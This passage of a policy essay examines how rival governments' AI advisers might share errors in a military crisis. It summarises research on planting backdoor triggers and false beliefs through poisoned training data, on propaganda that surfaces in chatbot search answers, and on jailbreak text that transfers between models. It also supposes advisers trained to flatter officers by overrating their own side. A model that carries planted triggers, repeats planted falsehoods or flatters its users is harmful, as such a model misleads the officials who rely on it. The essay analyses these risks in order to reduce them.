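If the advisers' errors are unrelated, the forgery causes a confrontation about 1 per cent of the time. This rises to 1.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.4 and 2.5 per cent if the advisers always err together. But if good communication between the capitals cut the chance of a confrontation when both advisers are fooled from 50 to 10 per cent, the 2.5 per cent would fall to 0.5 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the example shows how governments could reduce the danger without changing their models.

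### False material in training data

A third party could influence both sides' models by planting text in their training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Companies in rival countries train on many of the same public web pages, so the planted text could reach both sides' models even if the attacker did not know which models they used.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. One hundred planted documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest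 models' training text.

This shows that an attacker may not need to control a large share of the web, but not that 250 documents could make a model misjudge a foreign fleet. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that attackers still have to get their text into the training data. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far its training has progressed, so the number of documents needed may not always be constant.

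In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a false belief. They estimated that a small share of text planted on public web pages would survive the filters that developers use. They also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose of planted text, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent without the planted text. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the difference was less than 3 percentage points, though more of the effect survived in smaller models.

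The result is fairly reassuring, because officials would use models that have gone through this later training. Timing also limits the attacker. Text planted in a model's training data can't describe a ferry that sinks after the training cutoff. At most, it might give both models a general leaning, such as a tendency to blame mines for unexplained sinkings.

### False material in search results

A system that searches the web can pick up a forgery within hours of publication. The best evidence of how AI models handle planted material comes from audits of Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which published about 3.6 million articles across 150 web domains. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third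 of their answers. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2 per cent of answers, and the rest were inconclusive.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as false. They put 13 questions to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, and only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported the claims. Eight per cent listed Pravda sites among their sources. Almost all of these came from Microsoft's Copilot, and most were responses to questions about details that reputable media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues think such gaps, which they call data voids, explain the results better than a successful campaign to plant falsehoods in the models.

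Two audits from 2026 found higher rates. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 per cent used them without naming their source, and 52 per cent refuted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that an American and a French model repeated contested or false claims at almost the same rate.

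| Audit | Models | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Leading chatbots combined | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% in Britain and in Switzerland |
| | Copilot and Grok-2 | 3.8% in Switzerland |
| | All four chatbots in both countries | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models combined | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% |
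| | Mistral Large | 71% |

The audits used different questions and counting methods, so the table does not show that chatbots have become more susceptible to propaganda. Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that earlier audits overstated the problem, mainly because they were too small. In their larger study, leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat Kremlin propaganda than previous work had suggested. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also called it into question.

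Much of the disagreement may be due to the choice of topic. Chatbots seem to handle well-known propaganda about Ukraine fairly well, because reliable sources have already debunked it. They do much worse when only propagandists have written about a subject. The first hours of a crisis may resemble the second case, since a forgery about the ferry could appear before any journalist reaches the strait.

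The audits are weaker evidence about whether two rival governments would be fooled together. None of those described here includes results for a Chinese model, and two models with equal rates may have repeated different claims. If Claude's and Mistral's errors were unrelated, both would still have repeated the claims on about half of the questions.

Blocking a hostile website may not keep its material out of a model's answers. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes a Reporters Without Borders investigation that found most chatbots gave users access to content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions.

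An isolated military network offers better protection, because a model on it can't search the public web. The PLA asked for such a network in its May 2026 tender. But isolation doesn't remove anything a model learned in training, and analysts may still bring in public reports by hand. A forgery could then reach the model inside an analyst's summary, without the signs that would have made its origin suspicious.

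### Weaknesses that carry over between models

There is also direct evidence that a weakness in one model can exist in another. In 2023 a team led by Andy Zou found that text designed to overcome the safety training of open models also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that weaknesses in how models respond to ordinary text can carry over, but those tied to one model's internal representations mostly do not, unless the two models' representations are very similar. The attacks' success on other models ranged from none to complete, with some indication that it was higher within a model family.

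These experiments tested whether models would answer harmful requests, not whether a false intelligence report would mislead them. They suggest that separately built models can share a weakness, but they can't show how often one forgery would fool both. A forger may not need a technical weakness, because a plausible lie that fits both models' training data about naval mines could mislead them the same way it misleads people.

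### Checks by officials and between capitals

Even if both advisers accept the forgery, officials can check it against other evidence. A navy can send divers to the wreck, question survivors or study sonar recordings from before the explosion. To defeat all these checks, a forger would have to fake several kinds of evidence, some of which only the government's own sensors can produce. This is probably the strongest objection to the scenario, but the checks take time, and they are less independent than they look if the same AI adviser summarises all of them for the minister.

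More evidence does not always prevent a false alarm. Johnson notes that the United States had an extensive early warning system during the Cuban missile crisis but still took a false report of an imminent Soviet attack seriously. No war followed, which shows that a government can believe a false warning for a while without acting on it.

If officials on both sides do accept the forgery, the governments can still talk. Schelling suggested that after an accident or a third party's mischief, each side should tell the other that it does not regard the event as an attack. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In the ferry case, A could tell B that it had laid no mines, but B might not believe this, since a guilty government would say the same. To address this kind of doubt, Schelling also proposed letting observers from the other side see evidence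 for themselves. A could invite B's officers to join its own in inspecting the wreck.

Standing down is also difficult, because once both navies are on high alert, the one that relaxes first may be open to attack. Schelling therefore wanted governments to plan in advance how they would relax together. He also favoured nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, because a government that could still retaliate afterwards has less reason to act on a doubtful report. Its rival knows this and can be calmer too. This protection works even if both sides' AI advisers are wrong.

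### Who might try it

There has never been a catalytic nuclear war, and no third party is publicly known to have used AI advisers to turn two governments against each other. A successful deception might stay secret, but the lack of known cases is still a reason to consider the danger small. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that individually safe AI systems can be unsafe in combination, but it likewise describes many of the threats as possible rather than widely observed.

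States are the third parties most likely to have the means. Russia, for example, already has large networks for spreading false stories, though the audits contain no evidence that it has used them to start a war between two other countries. A state might hope that a crisis would keep two rivals occupied or divide them. It would have much less reason to want a nuclear war, which could harm it too, and it could not be sure that the crisis would stop short of one. If investigators traced the forgery to that state, both rivals would have reason to punish it.

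A smaller state might want a powerful ally to fight its enemy. It would have a stronger motive and might be able to forge one piece of evidence, but if the forgery were discovered, it could lose the ally it depends on for its safety.

Terrorist groups, especially those that welcome catastrophe, would have less to fear from exposure. Johnson thinks less sophisticated groups probably can't attack early warning systems, but expects AI to make such operations easier. They can already make a fake video or report, but getting two governments to believe it long enough to act is much harder.

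Someone inside one of the two governments, though not a third party in the usual sense, could be more dangerous than any of these outsiders. In the novel *Red Alert*, which Schelling admired, an American general who thinks war is inevitable tries to force the country to strike first. Such an insider could put false material directly into an isolated network and would know which checks it had to pass. To deceive the rival's adviser as well, the insider would still have to get a falsehood to the other side.

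## What pushes rival governments' AI advice apart

Even if two governments start with similar AI advisers, several factors can make the advice differ. Laws restrict the use of the other side's models, militaries train models on their own secret data, and each side installs new versions at its own pace. A government can also choose to consult several models, and its officials can reject advice that looks wrong. Some of these factors change how the advice reads but not which questions it gets wrong. Others change the errors, but this doesn't always make a crisis safer.

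### Laws and company policies

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the most direct American restriction, a Department of Homeland Security order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek. The department issued the order in July and published it on 20 October. The order does not cover the armed forces' networks or the civilian agencies' national security systems, where officials would most likely seek advice in a crisis. There is no public sign that DeepSeek runs on those networks, and other rules may keep it off them. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses can still use DeepSeek.

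OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, although US officials say that Chinese developers have got around such limits. The US government has also tried broader restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models, but the restrictions were later lifted, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026).

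China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for national defence. It would also restrict exports of other advanced models. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), this restriction would cover a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it is among the world's ten most capable models.

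The exemptions matter more for shared errors. Foreign users could still reach Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not apply to technology already public. DeepSeek V4 Pro is among the ten most capable models, but 荣 expects the rules to have no real effect on it because DeepSeek has published its weights. The same goes for the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. China would keep at home the models trained on its secrets, which probably resemble American models least, and would continue to share models that learned largely from public text.

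Such laws could reduce shared errors most if rival governments used the same model. Suppose each government's adviser errs on 30 questions in 100. If both used the same model, they would err together on nearly all 30. If a law made one of them switch to another company's model, the correlation might fall to about 0.4 and the number of shared errors to about 17. But the known American and Chinese military systems already run on different companies' models, and further separation might achieve very little. On the harder of Chen's tests, models from different companies were only slightly less correlated than models from the same company. At the error rates assumed here, that difference amounts to less than one shared error in 100 questions.

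China's content rules affect how its commercial models are trained. Since 2023 China has required AI services for the general public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules do not cover systems that an organisation uses only internally, but an army that adapts a commercial model also gets the training that made it comply. That training most clearly affects what a model will say about subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty, but it could also affect the model's estimates. A model that has learned to treat Taiwan as part of China might underrate how hard the Taiwanese would resist an invasion. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it happened, Chinese and American advice would differ because the Chinese advice contained an extra error.

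### Doctrine, secret reports and instructions

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much training on national doctrine and secret data lowers the error correlation between two models. The closest evidence comes from civilian experiments, and it is mixed. Models with the same base kept similar biases after different training, but heavy adaptation seemed to reduce shared failures more than light adaptation.

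Training a model on an army's manuals teaches it the army's vocabulary and preferred ways of fighting, but the manuals rarely contain anything that would correct a false belief about a foreign missile or show whether a particular fleet is about to attack. Two armies' manuals may also differ little, as those of the general staffs did in 1914.

Secret reports could change more, because they can supply facts that public text gets wrong. A state that owns a missile knows its true range, so its adviser need not repeat the false figure from the web. But a government's secrets tend to be most complete about its own forces, and they reveal least about what its rival intends. They also don't change how a model interprets evidence. In the naval case, each government's spies might report that the other's ships were loading ammunition. If both models treated that as preparation for an attack, both would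 give a false alarm, even though the two secret files had nothing in common.

Different instructions clearly change what models recommend. In one simulation, fewer than 50 words of instruction about de-escalation made a model less aggressive. This does not show that its estimates of its opponents became more accurate, or that its remaining errors became less like another model's. The evidence that language changes models' errors is slightly better, since switching from English to Chinese changed the mix of mistakes that six models made when matching slang expressions. It is unknown whether switching languages would also change the mix of errors in military estimates.

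### Older and newer versions

Two governments may use versions of a model that are a year or more apart, because one takes longer to approve new software. The older version will lack recent facts, so the two versions may give different advice on questions that depend on those facts. Older models are also usually less accurate, and Kim and colleagues found that less accurate models share fewer of their mistakes.

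When one government falls behind the other in AI, the correlation between their advisers' errors can fall even as shared errors become more common. Suppose two AI advisers each err 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.4. Both are then wrong 4.6 per cent of the time. If one adviser's error rate rises to 20 per cent and the correlation drops to 0.3, both are wrong 5.6 per cent of the time. Shared errors increase because the weaker adviser makes so many more mistakes that more of them coincide with the other's, despite the lower correlation.

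If a developer's update introduces a new fault, a government that waits six months to install it may hear about the fault from other users first. Two rivals that update on different schedules are also less likely to acquire the same fault in the same week.

### Consulting several models on purpose

A government that distrusts a single model can ask several. If it averages their estimates, its own errors will shrink, but they may become more like its rival's. Suppose each government averages n models, the two governments have no models in common, and the errors of any two models have correlation r. Then

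correlation between the two governments' errors = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The table uses r = 0.4 and sets the typical error of a single model at 1:

| Models that each government averages | Typical size of error | Correlation between the governments' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Averaging the models' answers cancels the mistakes unique to each model but leaves the ones they all share. Both governments end up better informed than before, but they share most of their remaining errors. An official may therefore learn more from looking at where the models disagree than from their average answer.

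A developer could try to train models that rarely fail together instead of buying different models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies how to produce k models that are each accurate and that seldom all misclassify the same case. The models sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not, and the training and test cases come from the same population.

Training the models on separate samples would solve the problem. If one model errs on a given case with probability q, k models trained this way will all err on it with probability qᵏ, but they need k times as much data. The paper's main theorem shows what a developer can achieve with one sample by training k times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training.

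The theorem requires a training method that is "pointwise replicable". This means that if the developer keeps the seed and changes the sample, the new model will give the same answer on any particular case with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is a small number. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples,

chance that all k models err on the case ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

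The proof takes three steps:

- Each seed has a usual answer to the case, which rarely depends on the sample. A seed whose usual answer is wrong errs at least half the time, so at most a share 2q of the seeds can be of this kind.
- On most samples, no more than a share √ρ of the seeds depart from their usual answer.
- A random seed therefore errs with probability at most 2q + √ρ. The k seeds are independent, so the chance that all of them err is at most this number to the power k.

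For example, if q is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, the bound is 4 per cent for two models and 0.8 per cent for three. It holds for at least 90 per cent of samples. By this guarantee, two models are barely better than one, and three are much better.

Replicable training needs so much data that, when only a few models are needed, the paper recommends dividing a larger dataset between them instead. A second theorem concerns cases missing from the data. If one case in 1,000 is of a rare type, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and all the models may then fail on that type. With five times as much data, the chance falls below 1 per cent. A bank can reduce this risk by collecting more loan records, but a defence ministry has no way to obtain five times as many examples of nuclear crises.

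The theorems do not cover language models that write free text or models built on a shared base, which the paper leaves for future work. They also assume that one developer trains all the models. A single government could use the idea to build a better panel of advisers, but rival governments would have to coordinate their training to make their models' errors independent. The paper's general warning applies in both cases: running several models gives false security unless they are based on independent data.

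### Officials who reject the advice

A model's error becomes a government's error only if officials accept it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls the best-known case of an officer rejecting a false warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly showed an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, but an officer who received a false warning from an AI adviser would also have to decide whether to believe it.

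People often fail to make Petrov's choice to doubt an automated system. Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored events with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it didn't report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other indicators, which were always correct, contradicted them.

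*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Whether the suggestion was right or wrong was random.

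People changed their first answer 23 per cent of the time after seeing a suggestion. This figure includes cases where the suggestion agreed with their first answer, so they had no reason to switch. If suggestions were right half the time, they contradicted the first answer about half the time, so people may have switched in nearly half of the cases where the suggestion disagreed with them.

The predicted chance of switching after an AI suggestion was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain that people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but do not yet recognise its limits. People also switched more often on harder images, and less often if they had done well in practice rounds.

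The experiment is limited evidence about crises. Switching was sometimes the right decision, since half the advice was presumably correct. The participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are a fair substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but ordinary adults are a poorer substitute for a minister who has a day and a staff of analysts to judge what a rival intends. Experienced people may be more independent, but Spiro's test of expert forecasters was too small to establish this.

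Even imperfect review can make a difference. Suppose again that two advisers each err 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.4, and that officials on each side catch half of their own adviser's errors. The result depends on whether they catch the same ones:

| Review by officials | Both governments misled | Only one misled | Correlation between governments' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 10.8% | 0.40 |
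| Each side catches half, independently | 1.2% | 7.7% | 0.19 |
| Both sides catch the same half of any shared errors | 2.3% | 5.4% | 0.43 |

If each government reviews its advice independently, the chance that both are misled falls by three quarters and the correlation between their errors halves. But officials in both capitals may spot the same errors and be convinced by the same ones. If so, review still halves the number of shared errors, but the remaining errors are as alike as before. The calculation also leaves out good advice that officials wrongly reject.

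States will probably differ in how well they review AI advice. Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to use AI in risky ways depends on its confidence in its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and let it retaliate. A state that fears losing those forces in a surprise attack has more reason to accept an unreliable system in exchange for speed than a state that trusts its forces and can let people check a warning. On this argument, the United States has little need to automate nuclear decisions, while North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting.

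Horowitz stresses that there is not yet enough evidence to confirm this. If it is true, review by officials would be weakest in the states with the least time to correct a mistake. Smaller nuclear powers are also more likely to depend on downloaded models, because they lack large AI industries. Two vulnerable neighbours could therefore have both similar models and little human review, even if the United States and China had neither problem.

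### When different advice is more dangerous

Correcting only one government's error can cause a war that the shared error would have prevented. Suppose A would win a war against B 70 per cent of the time, but both governments' models estimate A's chance at 40 per cent because public sources underrate its army. Fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed prize. A will then accept 0.3 or more of the prize, and B will concede up to 0.5, so they can reach a deal. Now suppose A trains its model on its own secret readiness reports, and the model correctly raises its estimate to 70 per cent. A will demand at least 0.6. B's model still estimates A's chance at 40 per cent, so B will concede no more than 0.5, and no deal is possible.

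In this example, B could at least learn something from A's tougher demands. Differences are more harmful when they come from flattery. Suppose developers train each side's adviser on ratings from that side's officers, who give higher marks to answers that predict their own victory. A's model will learn to overrate A, and B's will learn to overrate B. Before this training, both models might have overrated A, and that shared error left room for a deal. Now their errors run in opposite directions, and each government expects to win.

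By the usual measure, this would even look like progress, because errors in opposite directions count as negatively correlated.

Officers who choose a supplier may prefer one whose model agrees with them, which creates an ordinary incentive to train models to flatter. There is no public evidence that any armed force trains its models this way. Both rivals could end up with flattering models even if the models shared no lineage, so keeping them separate would not prevent the problem.

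### Which forces are growing

Legal separation grew on both sides in the second half of 2026, and each side's measures may encourage more. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American order on DeepSeek discriminatory and an abuse of the idea of national security. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of new models, the ones available to users elsewhere would gradually become outdated, and rival third states would lose a likely source of shared models.

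Commercial interests favor continued access to shared models. The Business Software Alliance argued for access to open-weight models by citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The House chairmen want to limit Chinese models, but they also warn that removing them once they are widely used would take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Downloaded copies would remain in use whatever either government decided about future exports.

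Adaptation is probably increasing too, because armed forces are now putting models on classified networks, where the models can use secret reports. But the underlying models are improving quickly, and better models have tended to share more of their remaining mistakes. Without measurements of military systems, no one can tell which effect is larger. The Pentagon now has several suppliers' models to compare, but nothing it has published suggests that it tests whether they fail on the same questions.

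Human review may be getting weaker. Many users of GenAI.mil are presumably moving from no experience of AI to a little, which is when Horowitz and Kahn found people most likely to follow its advice. As models become more reliable, officials will also see fewer of the mistakes that might keep them alert. Training or a well-publicised failure could help, though Horowitz warns that accidents can also make people reject systems that work.

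Diplomacy could also influence the advice governments get from AI. Chan reports that Washington and Beijing have made progress on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Nothing public suggests that it would cover bad advice. If it did, a government that found its model mistaking military exercises for attacks could warn its rival to check for the same fault. Their advice would then become more alike, because both would have stopped making the mistake.
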